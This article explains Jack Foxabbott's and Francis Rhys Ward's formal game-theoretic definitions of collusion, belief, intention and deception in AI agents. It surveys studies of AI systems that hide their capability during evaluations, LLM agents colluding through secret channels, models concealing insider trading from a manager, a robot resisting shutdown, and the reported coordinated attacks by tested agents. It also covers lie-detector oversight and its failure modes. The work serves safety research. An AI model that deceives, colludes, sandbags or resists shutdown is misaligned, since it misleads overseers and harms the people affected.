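# Jack Foxabbott's work on belief and deception in formal models of AI agents

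## Foxabbott's published work and the diagrams it uses

Jack Foxabbott is a researcher who builds game-theoretic models of AI agents. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which the outcome for each agent depends on what the others do, such as when a person decides whether to trust an AI system, or two AI systems bid against each other in a market. AI safety researchers use these models to define precisely words like "deceive" and "collude", which people otherwise apply loosely to software. Foxabbott co-wrote a definition of collusion and, later, an extension of the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), a standard diagram of games. The extension covers agents who are wrong about the game they are playing or about what the other players believe.

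### The papers

The earliest of his three papers is *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), which he wrote with Sam Deverett, Kaspar Senft, Samuel Dower and Lewis Hammond. It came out of AI Safety Hub Labs, a programme in which small teams of early-career researchers finish a safety project under a more senior supervisor, in this case Hammond. That summer's projects lasted 12 weeks, according to the programme's round-up, *Five projects from AI Safety Hub Labs 2023*. The paper then went to a workshop on multi-agent security at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference, and the workshop lists it as a spotlight.

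Foxabbott then wrote "A Causal Model of Theory-of-Mind in AI Agents" with Rohan Subramani, James Fox and Francis Rhys Ward. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about the beliefs and intentions of others. MATS, a research programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, names Foxabbott as its fellow on its page for the paper. A successor, *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025), appeared at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. It lists Foxabbott at the University of Oxford, with a Keble College email, and marks the three authors as equal contributors. MATS names Subramani as the fellow for this paper. Both papers centre on the extended diagram. The 2025 paper proves that the diagram is equivalent to an established kind of game and proposes a new way to predict what agents with mistaken beliefs will do.

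Ward, not Foxabbott, wrote the formal definitions of deception and intention that often come up alongside this work. Ward's co-authors were Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli, Tom Everitt and, for intention, Matt MacDermott. The 2025 paper cites these definitions as earlier uses of the same family of diagrams. Foxabbott's own views appear only in the three papers, all of which are joint work.

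### How a MAID works

A MAID consists of a diagram of a game and some numbers. The diagram has nodes joined by arrows, and following the arrows from a node never leads back to it. Some nodes stand for chance events and others for decisions, each of which belongs to one agent. The rest are utilities, each of which measures how well things turn out for a particular agent.

A car owner brings a mechanic a car whose brakes are worn with probability 0.3 and otherwise sound. The mechanic looks at the brakes and says either "replace" or "fine". The owner, who cannot judge brakes, hears the report and then pays for new ones or declines. The mechanic gets a utility of 1 if the owner pays and 0 otherwise. The owner gets a utility of −2 for buying new brakes, whatever the state of the old ones, −10 for driving away on worn brakes, and 0 for driving away on sound ones.

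This MAID has five nodes: the state of the brakes (chance), the mechanic's report and the owner's choice (decisions), and a utility for each person. The brakes and the owner's choice both affect the owner's utility, so each has an arrow into it. Only the owner's choice has an arrow into the mechanic's utility. The other two arrows are *information links*, which run into a decision and show what the agent observes before making it. One runs from the brakes to the mechanic's report, and the other from the report to the owner's choice. No link runs from the brakes to the owner's choice, so the owner has to decide without observing the brakes.

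The numbers in a MAID are conditional probabilities. For every node that is not a decision, the modeller states how likely each value is given the values of the nodes with arrows into it. Decisions get no such numbers in advance, because the agents supply them. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action for each thing the agent may observe. An honest mechanic's policy, for example, is to say "replace" with probability 1 if the brakes are worn and "fine" with probability 1 if they are sound. Once every agent has a policy, the probability of any complete course of events is a product. For brakes $b$, report $m$ and owner's choice $o$:

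$$\Pr(b,m,o)=P(b)\cdot\pi_M(m\mid b)\cdot\pi_O(o\mid m)$$

Here $\pi_M$ and $\pi_O$ are the two policies. An agent's *expected utility* is its average utility, with each course of events weighted by this probability. If an agent has several utility nodes, its utility is their sum. Some combinations of policies give the following results.

| Mechanic's policy | Owner's policy | Mechanic's expected utility | Owner's expected utility |
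|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | Pay only on hearing "replace" | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Always say "replace" | Pay only on hearing "replace" | 1 | −2 |
| Always say "replace" | Never pay | 0 | −3 |

The top row is the arrangement the owner would like, and it does not hold together. If the owner trusts the report, the mechanic does better by saying "replace" every time. In the vocabulary of game theory, honesty is not a *best response* to trust. A policy $\pi^i$ for agent $i$ is a best response to the other agents' policies $\pi^{-i}$ if no alternative policy $\hat\pi^i$ gives that agent a higher expected utility:

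$$\sum_{U\in \mathbf{U}^i}\mathbb{E}_{(\pi^i,\,\pi^{-i})}[U]\;\ge\;\sum_{U\in \mathbf{U}^i}\mathbb{E}_{(\hat\pi^i,\,\pi^{-i})}[U]\quad\text{for every }\hat\pi^i$$

where $\mathbf{U}^i$ is the set of agent $i$'s utility nodes.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per agent, each of which is a best response to the others. The middle row of the table is a Nash equilibrium. The mechanic already gets the highest possible payoff. The owner knows that "replace" carries no information but still pays, because paying costs 2, while driving off with a 0.3 chance of worn brakes costs 3 on average. No equilibrium of this game contains an honest mechanic, because the owner's only best response to honesty is trust, and the mechanic can then gain by being dishonest.

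In this equilibrium, the owner never hears "fine". The owner's policy must still specify an action for that case, but the choice doesn't affect anyone's expected utility, and any choice satisfies the definition of equilibrium. This is harmless in the garage example but causes more trouble when agents disagree about which game they are in.

Adding an information link from the brakes to the owner's choice lets the owner see the brakes' condition too. The owner's best policy is then to pay exactly when the brakes are worn and to ignore the report. The mechanic gets 0.3 whatever he says, so he loses nothing by being honest. With the link, honest reporting can be part of an equilibrium, which it could not be before.

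The same game can also be written in a more traditional form, the extensive-form game, which is a tree with a branch for every possible sequence of events. The tree for the brakes game has eight endings. Earlier work by Hammond and others showed how to translate between trees and MAIDs without changing anyone's expected utility, so the equilibria stay the same. A MAID is more compact and shows directly which variables depend on which. Hammond and co-authors later gave the arrows a causal reading, so that a modeller can ask what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable. MAIDs read this way are called *causal games*, and Ward's definition of deception uses a version of them.

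The reasoning about the garage assumed that both people know the diagram is correct, that each knows the other knows it, and so on without end. The diagram does not show this assumption. Suppose instead that the owner can judge brakes but the mechanic does not know this. The true game then has an extra information link that is missing from the mechanic's picture of it. A single MAID cannot represent both the true game and the mechanic's picture, so Foxabbott and colleagues developed incomplete information MAIDs to do so.

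### The definition of collusion

The 2023 collusion paper uses a different model, the *partially observable stochastic game*, which runs over many steps. At each step, each agent receives its own observation, which may reveal only part of the world's state, and chooses an action. The state and the actions together determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. An agent's utility $U$ is its expected total reward over the game, usually with later rewards counting for less. The paper's abstract contrasts this general setting with the narrow ones in earlier work on collusion.

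The definition compares two sets of policies, a baseline $\pi$ and an alternative $\pi'$. Pick out a group of at least two colluders, $C$, and a separate group of at least one victim, $V$. Then $\pi'$ is *weakly collusive* relative to $\pi$ if every colluder does better under it and every victim does worse:

$$U^j(\pi')>U^j(\pi)\ \text{ for all } j\in C,\qquad U^i(\pi')<U^i(\pi)\ \text{ for all } i\in V$$

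It is *strongly collusive* if, in addition, $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are both Nash equilibria.

The extra condition excludes some cases that meet the definition of weak collusion even though nobody colluded. Suppose two of three card players happen to read the same good book on strategy and start winning at the third's expense. This is weak collusion, but it is not strong collusion if either reader could have gained by improving alone, because then the old policies were not an equilibrium. When the old policies are an equilibrium, no colluder can gain by changing its own policy alone, so each one's gain depends on a change in somebody else's. Because the new policies are also an equilibrium, no colluder can gain by abandoning them alone.

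The definition of collusion requires joint benefit at someone else's expense. It does not require a secret agreement or an intention to work together, although the everyday use of the word usually implies both. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) restates the reasons. The victims suffer the same harm whether or not the colluders hide what they are doing, and Foxabbott and his co-authors did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions.

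The other half of the paper is about preventing collusion. The abstract reports three interventions that change the game itself, with theoretical and experimental results showing that they reduce collusion. This is mechanism design, the branch of economics in which a designer sets the rules so that self-interested players behave well.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) later applied the definition in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. They studied language models playing Liar's Bar, a four-player bluffing game in which a player can challenge the previous player's claim about their cards, and compared ordinary play with games in which two of the players had a secret message channel. With the channel, the pair's mean score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points a game, while the other two players' mean fell from 3.89 to 3.06. This meets the weak definition, though the victims'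 loss is small compared with the colluders' gain. Zeng and Rudzicz did not test for strong collusion, since language models need not play equilibria and checking would have required a separate analysis. The scores alone therefore do not rule out the case of the two readers of the strategy book. The messages are better evidence of coordination, since 73.7% of them contained commitments not to challenge the partner.

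Rose and colleagues think the definition is the wrong one for language models. They mainly object that it needs a utility for every agent and treats those utilities as exactly known, when it is not clear that a language model has coherent utilities. They conclude that the definition requires intention after all, but this goes too far. A utility in a stochastic game is a number the modeller assigns to what happens, and it can go up without the agent wanting anything. Zeng and Rudzicz, for example, used the points that their card game awards. The objection about utilities still holds for most deployed agents, because nobody has written down a scoring rule for them.

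Their example is the 2026 incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI coordinated attacks on outside parties, including the AI company Hugging Face. None of the agents was worse off. The victim was a company outside the game, and the definition allows only players as victims. A modeller could add Hugging Face as a player with no moves, but would then have to decide its utility, which brings back the same difficulty.

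Rose and colleagues also object to sorting agents into fixed colluders and victims, because an agent may help a partner early in a game and be harmed by that partner later. A utility summed over the whole game does not separate the two episodes. They also hold that agents who never communicate, even indirectly, are only coordinating rather than colluding. This disagreement is about what "collusion" should cover. Two pricing programs that each learn to keep prices high may never exchange a message, but their customers still pay the higher price, which is the reason for leaving secrecy out of the definition. Rose and colleagues do soften the requirement by counting observation of another agent's past actions as communication, so programs that watch each other's prices would meet it.

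Under their replacement definition, a group colludes when its members have communicated and each then takes a harmful action. Ideally the communication would have to cause the action, but testing that means rerunning events without the message, so their working version requires only that the two be correlated. Instead of using utilities, it relies on an outside party, such as the platform's operator, to decide which actions are harmful.

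## How Ward and colleagues define deception and intention

The mechanic who says "replace" to everyone looks like a deceiver, but the diagram of the brakes game shows only events, actions and payoffs, not what anyone believes or intends. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt define belief and intention by what an agent would do if circumstances were different, and use both to define deception.

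The definitions use *structural causal games*, in which the modeller puts all the randomness into separate background variables. Fixed rules then determine every other event from those variables and the agents' policies. A *setting* assigns a value to every background variable. The modeller can therefore take a single case, such as a customer whose brakes are sound, change one thing about it and work out what would have happened.

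### Belief

An agent believes a proposition $\varphi$, such as "the brakes are worn", if it acts as it would after observing that $\varphi$ is true, and would act differently after observing that $\varphi$ is false. Let $D(e)$ be the agent's decision in setting $e$, and let the subscripts show what the agent has observed:

$$D(e)=D_{\varphi=\text{true}}(e)\;\neq\;D_{\varphi=\text{false}}(e)$$

The inequality covers cases where an agent's behaviour doesn't show what it believes. Someone who carries an umbrella every day acts both as though it will rain and as though it won't. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026), which restates and builds on Ward's definitions, calls such a belief unidentifiable from behaviour. It also follows that an agent cannot believe a proposition and its opposite at once, and cannot be wrong about something it directly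 observes.

Under this definition, an agent can believe something it considers unlikely. In the equilibrium where the mechanic always says "replace", the owner pays. The owner would also pay after seeing that the brakes were worn, and would decline after seeing that they were sound, so by the definition the owner believes that the brakes are worn. Yet the owner thinks the chance of this is only 0.3, and pays because driving off has a worse expected outcome. The definition gives odd results whenever an agent is hedging. By the same reasoning, it implies that people who insure their houses against fire believe that their houses will burn down.

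### Intention

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Most people would say he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use this example in *The Reasons that Agents Act* to explain their test for intention. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, provided that action was also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. Bob would have left the garage alone if he had been going to get the money anyway, but he would still have lit the fire if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway, so by this test he intended only to get the money.

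Under the test, an agent also intends the steps towards its goal. A robot sent to fetch coffee may resist a person who tries to switch it off. If it were guaranteed to stay on, it would not need to resist, so it resists with the intention of staying on. AI safety researchers call such an aim an instrumental goal.

Ward and colleagues define only direct intent, so their definition excludes a harm that an agent foresees but has no use for. Legal usage also includes indirect intent. For example, a person who bombs a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends the passengers' deaths, because they are an almost certain side effect.

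The formal version has to handle two complications. A donor may give to charity to help people, to impress friends and to get a tax deduction, when no one of these would be enough alone. An agent may also intend an outcome in some settings but not in others. A spy who signals submarines towards a minefield intends them to go there when they follow the signal, but not when the signal fails and they happen to go there by chance. The formal test therefore fixes a set of outcomes $Y$, each in chosen settings $W$, at the values they take under the agent's actual policy $\pi$. It then asks whether an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ would do at least as well:

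$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U_{Y_\pi\mid W}\Big]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in $Y$ were guaranteed. No smaller set of outcomes or settings may pass the test, which excludes side effects that don't motivate the agent, such as the charity newsletter the donor also starts to receive.

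An agent can therefore intend only what it thinks it can affect. It can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path of arrows from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility.

Ward and colleagues apply the test to the world as the agent believes it to be. In their example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wants his uncle dead but does not intend this death, because he believes the pedestrian and his uncle are different people. Representing the example takes two diagrams, one for the facts and one for what Louis believes.

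### The conditions for deception

An agent $S$ deceives an agent $T$ about a proposition $\varphi$ if:

1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision;
2. $T$ believes $\varphi$, and $\varphi$ is false;
3. $S$ does not believe $\varphi$.

Deception must be intentional under this definition, so causing a false belief as a side effect does not count. Suppose an apprentice mechanic, who earns the same whatever customers buy, leaves a car with good brakes on the lift because the yard is full. The car's owner walks past, concludes that the brakes are worn and orders new ones. The apprentice knows the brakes are fine, but he would have left the car there even if the order had been guaranteed, so he did not intend to cause the order and did not deceive the owner.

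An attempt to deceive someone counts as deception only if they end up with a false belief. If the mechanic says "replace" without looking and the brakes turn out to be worn, the owner believes something true, so the mechanic has not deceived them.

The condition on $S$'s own belief excludes honest mistakes. A mechanic who wants a sale may sincerely report worn brakes because his gauge is faulty. He intends the owner's decision, and the owner ends up with a false belief, but the mechanic holds the same belief, so this is not deception. The condition also excludes misleading advice that the adviser follows himself, as when a mechanic tells customers that squeaking brakes are always worn and replaces his own whenever they squeak.

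The definition depends on whether $S$ believes the false proposition, not whether $S$ believes the words spoken. A mechanic who looks at sound brakes and truthfully says, "I've seen brakes like these fail" can deceive without lying. Starace and colleagues describe a deceptive AI game character that used misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8% of the time, so a check for false statements would have missed most of its deception.

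*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) gives full payoffs for the war game, a worked example. The defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and knows which it is. The attacker sees only whether the defender defends or retreats, and then decides whether to attack. The attacker gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender gets 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. These payoffs give the following expected utilities.

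| Defender's policy | Attacker's policy | Defender's expected utility | Attacker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | Attack only on seeing a retreat | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | Attack only on seeing a retreat | 2.8 | 1 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | Never attack | 3 | 0.9 |

The policies in the top row form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the defender is weak. It defends, and the attacker does not attack. The attacker would also not have attacked if it had observed that the defender was strong, but would have attacked if it had observed that the defender was weak. The attacker therefore falsely believes that the defender is strong.

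The test for intention compares the defender's policy with the honest one. Honesty currently gives it 2.8 instead of 2.9. If peace were guaranteed, honesty would give it 3, so the weak defender defends in order to prevent an attack. Finally, the defender does not believe that it is strong, because it has seen that it is weak and, since it defends either way, its behaviour shows no such belief. All the conditions hold, so the weak defender deceives the attacker.

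The attacker knows that weak defenders also defend, and it still puts the chance of a strong defender at 0.9. Its belief is false only in the sense that the insured householder's is. Foxabbott and colleagues use a game with a similar structure, in which an AI system undergoes an evaluation.

In the brakes game, whether the mechanic deceives can depend on how the owner would respond to "fine", which the mechanic never says. If the owner would decline to pay, the mechanic's report causes the payment, and he deceives every owner whose brakes are sound. If the owner would pay regardless, the mechanic cannot affect the payment, so he cannot intend it and does not deceive. An observer would see the same events in both cases, so telling them apart requires an experiment that changes the circumstances.

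### A definition without intention

Some researchers prefer to define deception without referring to intention, as Foxabbott and his co-authors did when they defined collusion. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in their survey *AI Deception*, adapt a definition from the study of animal signals. They call a signal deceptive if it leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that belief conflicts with the sender's own.

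The two definitions differ on whether a lie that happens to be true is deception. Suppose the mechanic wrongly thinks the brakes are sound and says "replace" to make a sale, so the owner now believes they are worn. This is deception under the survey's definition because the owner's belief conflicts with the mechanic's, but not under Ward's because the owner's belief is true. The survey's definition avoids intention but still requires an account of what the sender believes, which is just as hard to establish for an AI system.

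Accidental benefits are a problem for the survey's approach. A chatbot may invent a reference by mistake, and an impressed user may then rate the answer highly. To exclude such cases, Chen and colleagues look for three further signs of strategy: the false signal becomes more likely as its benefit grows, it recurs in similar contexts, and it changes what the receiver believes and does. Checking whether a signal depends on its benefit is close to Ward's test of intention, so the two definitions are closer in practice than the dispute about intention suggests.

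### Reducing deception in small games

Sahbane and colleagues used Ward's definition to compare two ways of training agents not to deceive. The first, *path-specific objectives*, removes the arrow through which the agent could benefit from influencing the other player. In the war game, the defender trains as though its action had no effect on the attacker. It can then gain only the payoff for doing what suits its type, so it learns to retreat when weak.

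The second method, *shielding*, starts from a policy known to be honest. The program computes a policy with higher utility and checks, in every setting, whether that policy would deceive the other player. It adopts the new policy only if it finds no deception.

Their second game shows why the difference matters. The agent sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a message to a player who must guess the number. The agent usually gains when the guess is right. In a random tenth of games, it gains more if the player guesses the next number up, or 0 if the number is 2. The player's best strategy is to trust every message, even from an agent that lies in those games.

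Without a safeguard, the agents learned the deceptive policy in both games. Shielding and path-specific objectives both prevented this. With shielding, the agents also learned the best honest policy in both games, but with path-specific objectives they did so only in the war game. In the guessing game, the agent can gain only by influencing the other player, so an agent trained without that influence has nothing to learn. Path-specific objectives rule out teaching and persuasion along with deception.

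This was a proof of concept. Each player moves once, the other player's policy never changes, and the best policies are easy to find by hand. Checking every setting may be infeasible in a larger problem, and shielding requires an honest policy to start from. The program also checks only a proposition specified in advance, so it would miss deception about anything else.

Researchers have since tried similar monitoring on large language models, using a trained lie detector instead of an exhaustive check. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the detector flags suspicious responses during training and sends them to expensive, trusted reviewers. With a detector that catches 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in models with 1 billion parameters to 14% in those with 405 billion. The research organisation FAR.AI warns that the detector can flag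 too many honest responses for reviewers to check if its training data differ from the data used to train the model.

### Testing language models

Nobody can write down a real AI system's own model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test of intention. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this test agrees with their original definition if the agent maximises expected utility under every such guarantee and gives up its default policy only for a strict gain.

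Ward and colleagues first applied the test to existing results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not, on its own, its reason for running right. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, so it did intend to get the coin.

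Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it intended the user to get medical help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped giving hints when the user said "banana", but not when the user said "apple". These were single demonstrations, so they don't show how often GPT-4 behaves this way.

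In one demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test shows that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead have failed to recognise what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the mention of C-4 may have made it weigh harm more heavily against helpfulness. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. A modeller can rule out an attack in the war game without changing anything else, but a prompt does not allow such an isolated change.

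In *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, Hofstätter, Ward and colleagues (2023) applied a behavioural definition of belief to language models. They did this work in the same summer programme that produced Foxabbott's collusion paper. They proposed several ways to elicit a model's beliefs and argued that consistent beliefs are an important part of being an agent. They left a proper evaluation of intention to later work.

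Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that such evidence is usually enough. They attribute beliefs to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour, so they do not object to behavioural accounts of belief in general. They worry instead that inferring a belief from an action usually requires knowing what the agent wants. Most animals want food and safety, but nobody is sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything. The war game avoids this difficulty because the modeller writes down the payoffs.

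A model's apparent beliefs can also change with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise, and they suspect that the prompt had changed its belief. If so, Gemini was not lying when it called itself Qwen. But when a benchmark cast Gemini as characters such as a secret agent, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always brought back its usual identity, so its false statements in character may have been fiction rather than attempts to mislead.

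Ward's conditions can settle some ambiguous cases. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which the user says a correct answer will help them build a bioweapon. Google's Gemma model often gave a wrong answer and then told the user it was trying to disrupt the plan. A user who reads the whole reply has no reason to believe the answer, so the reply would not be deceptive under Ward's definition.

Smith and colleagues give a harder case, a dog that whines at the door as though it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. They distinguish a dog that has merely learned that whining opens doors from one that whines because of what its owner will think, and count only the second as strategic deception. They cite Ward's paper for their notion of strategic deception, but Ward's conditions hold for both dogs. Either dog would stop whining if the door were open, and the owner acts on a false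 belief that the dog does not share. The definition requires an intention to cause the owner's decision, not the owner's belief, so it includes trained habits. Smith and colleagues, however, want detectors for AI systems that plan around what their overseers believe, and they argue that the field lacks clear examples of such planning to test detectors on.

Anthropic has since trained lie detectors on lies it elicited from open-weight models in 12 settings. It hypothesized that earlier detectors failed because they were trained on lies the models would not have told on their own. The new examples are more natural, but someone still has to decide which statements the model believed.

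Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects to inferring deception from outputs alone. He imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and then denies it, although nothing in it aims to mislead. This is a good objection to definitions based only on outputs, but Ward's definition already excludes this system, because guaranteeing the outcome would not change how the coins land.

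His experiments come closer to what Ward's definition requires, because they vary the circumstances and measure the model's preference between answers before it picks one. In one, a trading agent has used a secret tip and must report to its manager. When the manager did not already know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in Google's Gemma 4 and 13 points higher in Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. This suggests that the models preferred concealment partly because it could mislead the manager. But the size of the effect depended heavily on wording. With negatively framed questions, it shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

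Another result counts against treating these models as the consistent maximisers that Ward's equivalence proof assumes. Shkolnikov told the agent to maximise returns, which should make it conceal the tip less when concealment loses money. With positively framed questions, the instruction instead raised concealment when it lost money, by 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen. He treats this comparison as exploratory because the results of checks on whether the models had represented the payoffs correctly fell below his standard.

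Shkolnikov also argues that no experiment so far has shown that a model's deceptive goal was its own rather than supplied by the prompt or by training. Ward's definition does not require the goal to be the agent's own. An agent that misleads someone to pursue an assigned goal can meet all the conditions, just as a mechanic can deceive a customer on his employer's orders.

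## Representing agents that are wrong about the game

Louis was wrong only about the facts, but when several agents interact, each can also be wrong about what the others believe. The incomplete information MAIDs (II-MAIDs) of Foxabbott and colleagues can represent both kinds of mistake. Their paper's running example is an AI system that mistakes a test of its honesty for a test of its capabilities.

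### The evaluation game

A human is deciding whether to deploy an AI system whose capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The AI observes its own capability and reports "high" or "low" before the human decides. The AI gets a utility of 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise.

The human is testing for honesty, and sees both the report and the true capability. The AI believes that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and sees only the report. It is also wrong about what the human wants:

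| Outcome | Human's utility in the real game | Human's utility in the AI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Human does not deploy | 0 | 0 |
| Human deploys a low-capability AI that reported "low" | 1 | 1 |
| Human deploys a low-capability AI that reported "high" | −5 | 1 |
| Human deploys a high-capability AI that reported "high" | 1 | −5 |
| Human deploys a high-capability AI that reported "low" | −5 | −5 |

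The AI does best in the real game by being honest, because the human wants to deploy only honest systems, but in the game it believes it is playing, it does best by always reporting "low". One would therefore expect a highly capable AI to hide its capability, and the human, who can see that capability, to refuse to deploy the AI.

The expected behaviour combines the AI's policy from its own version of the game with the human's policy from the real game. An ordinary MAID of either version does not give this prediction, because analysing a MAID means assuming that the diagram is common knowledge. In the real game, an AI that knew the diagram would gain by switching to honesty. In the AI's version, the human cannot check the report against the capability, because the diagram has no information link from the capability to the human's decision.

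### Games with beliefs attached

An II-MAID consists of a set of agents $\mathbf{N}$, a set of *subjective MAIDs* $\mathbf{S}$, and one member of that set, $S^*$, which describes the real situation. Foxabbott and colleagues call $S^*$ the *objective model*, though they note that it can also stand for the modeller's own view of the situation. Each subjective MAID contains a game and every agent's beliefs:

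$$S=\big(\mathcal{M}^S,\,(P_i^S)_{i\in \mathbf{N}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^S$ is an ordinary MAID, and $P_i^S(S')$ is the probability that agent $i$ gives to $S'$ when the real situation is $S$. The beliefs are about whole subjective MAIDs, so they cover the other agents' beliefs as well as the game.

The evaluation game needs only two subjective MAIDs. Let $\mathcal{M}^H$ be the honesty test and $\mathcal{M}^A$ the capability test:

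$$S^H=\big(\mathcal{M}^H,\;P_H(S^H)=1,\;P_A(S^A)=1\big)$$
$$S^A=\big(\mathcal{M}^A,\;P_H(S^A)=1,\;P_A(S^A)=1\big)$$

The objective model is $S^H$, in which the human is certain of $S^H$ and the AI is certain of $S^A$. The human's beliefs in $S^A$ therefore determine what the AI thinks the human believes. In $S^A$, both agents are certain of $S^A$, so the AI thinks the human also believes this is a capability test. The same reasoning applies at every further level of belief, so the AI always thinks that everyone agrees about the test.

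The human's beliefs are correct at every level. The human knows that the game is an honesty test, that the AI believes it is a capability test, and that the AI thinks the human believes this too. Two short definitions describe an endless hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs because each can refer to the other and to itself.

If agents are uncertain, the same lookup gives an average. In situation $S$, agent $i$ expects agent $j$ to give $S''$ the probability

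$$\sum_{S'\in \mathbf{S}}P_i^S(S')\,P_j^{S'}(S'')$$

Suppose a more suspicious AI gives the honesty test $S^H$ a probability of 0.2 and the capability test $S^A$ a probability of 0.8. The human is certain of $S^H$ in $S^H$ and gives it a probability of 0 in $S^A$. The AI therefore expects the human to give $S^H$ a probability of 0.2 on average, although it knows that the human's actual probability is either 0 or 1.

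Foxabbott and colleagues place one restriction on beliefs, the *coherence condition*:

$$P_i^S\big(\{S'\in \mathbf{S}:P_i^{S'}=P_i^S\}\big)=1$$

This means that agents know their own beliefs, because they give probability only to situations in which they have the beliefs they actually have. The mistaken AI satisfies the condition because it is certain of $S^A$ in both situations, so its beliefs are coherent even though they are entirely false. It would fail the condition if its beliefs in $S^A$ pointed to $S^H$, because it would then be certain of a capability test while thinking that it was certain of an honesty test.

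### Why a common prior does not fit

The economist John Harsanyi developed the standard treatment of such uncertainty in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III* (1967). His method turns the problem into an ordinary game by adding an opening chance move that settles everything the players are unsure about, including one another's beliefs. Each player then observes only part of the result.

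The method requires a *common prior*, a single starting distribution from which all the players' beliefs follow by Bayesian updating. Card players are a natural example. Before the deal they agree on the chance of every hand, and afterwards they disagree only because each has seen different cards. For an II-MAID, a common prior $p$ has to satisfy the following equation for every agent $i$ and every subjective MAID $S'$:

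$$p(S')=\sum_{S\in\mathbf{S}}P_i^S(S')\,p(S)$$

The AI in the evaluation game gives $S^H$ no probability in either situation. Applying the equation to its beliefs gives

$$p(S^H)=P_A^{S^H}(S^H)\,p(S^H)+P_A^{S^A}(S^H)\,p(S^A)$$
$$=0\cdot p(S^H)+0\cdot p(S^A)=0$$

The equation has a solution, a prior that puts all the probability on $S^A$. But the real situation is $S^H$, which has probability zero under this prior, and Bayesian updating cannot take the human from zero to certainty that $S^H$ is real.

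The failure depends on the AI being completely certain. The suspicious AI gives the honesty test a probability of 0.2, and a common prior can do the same. A modeller who wants to keep Harsanyi's method could therefore have the AI give the test a tiny probability, say one in a million, instead of zero. But the common prior would then also be one in a million, which would imply that the human once thought the test almost impossible too. That would be odd, because the human designed the test.

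Allowing agents to be uncertain does not always make their beliefs fit a common prior. If two people share all their evidence and openly assign probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 to the same event, no common prior produces both numbers. Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook result that consistent beliefs have measure zero among all possible beliefs, so beliefs picked at random would almost never fit a common prior. But real beliefs are not random, and agents who learn from the same world may agree far more often than this result suggests.

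### Planning for impossible events

A policy in an ordinary MAID covers everything the agent might observe in one game, but in an II-MAID it has to cover several games at once. An *information set* in an II-MAID consists of what the agent observes at a decision and the actions it can choose from. If these are the same in two games, the agent cannot tell the games apart at that point, so its policy must prescribe the same behaviour in both.

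The AI has two information sets in the evaluation game, one for low capability and one for high. In both, the AI can't tell which test it is taking. The human has six information sets. Four are the combinations of capability and report that the human might see in the real game. The other two are for the AI's version, where the human would see only the report.

The human's policy therefore includes a response to seeing a report without the capability, although the human is certain that this will never happen. The AI expects it to happen, and its choice of report depends on what it thinks the human would then do. The definition of an agent's expected utility shows why:

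$$\mathcal{U}^i_{S^*}(\pi)=\sum_{S\in\mathbf{S}}P_i^{S^*}(S)\sum_{U\in\mathbf{U}^i(S)}\mathbb{E}_S^{\pi}[U]$$

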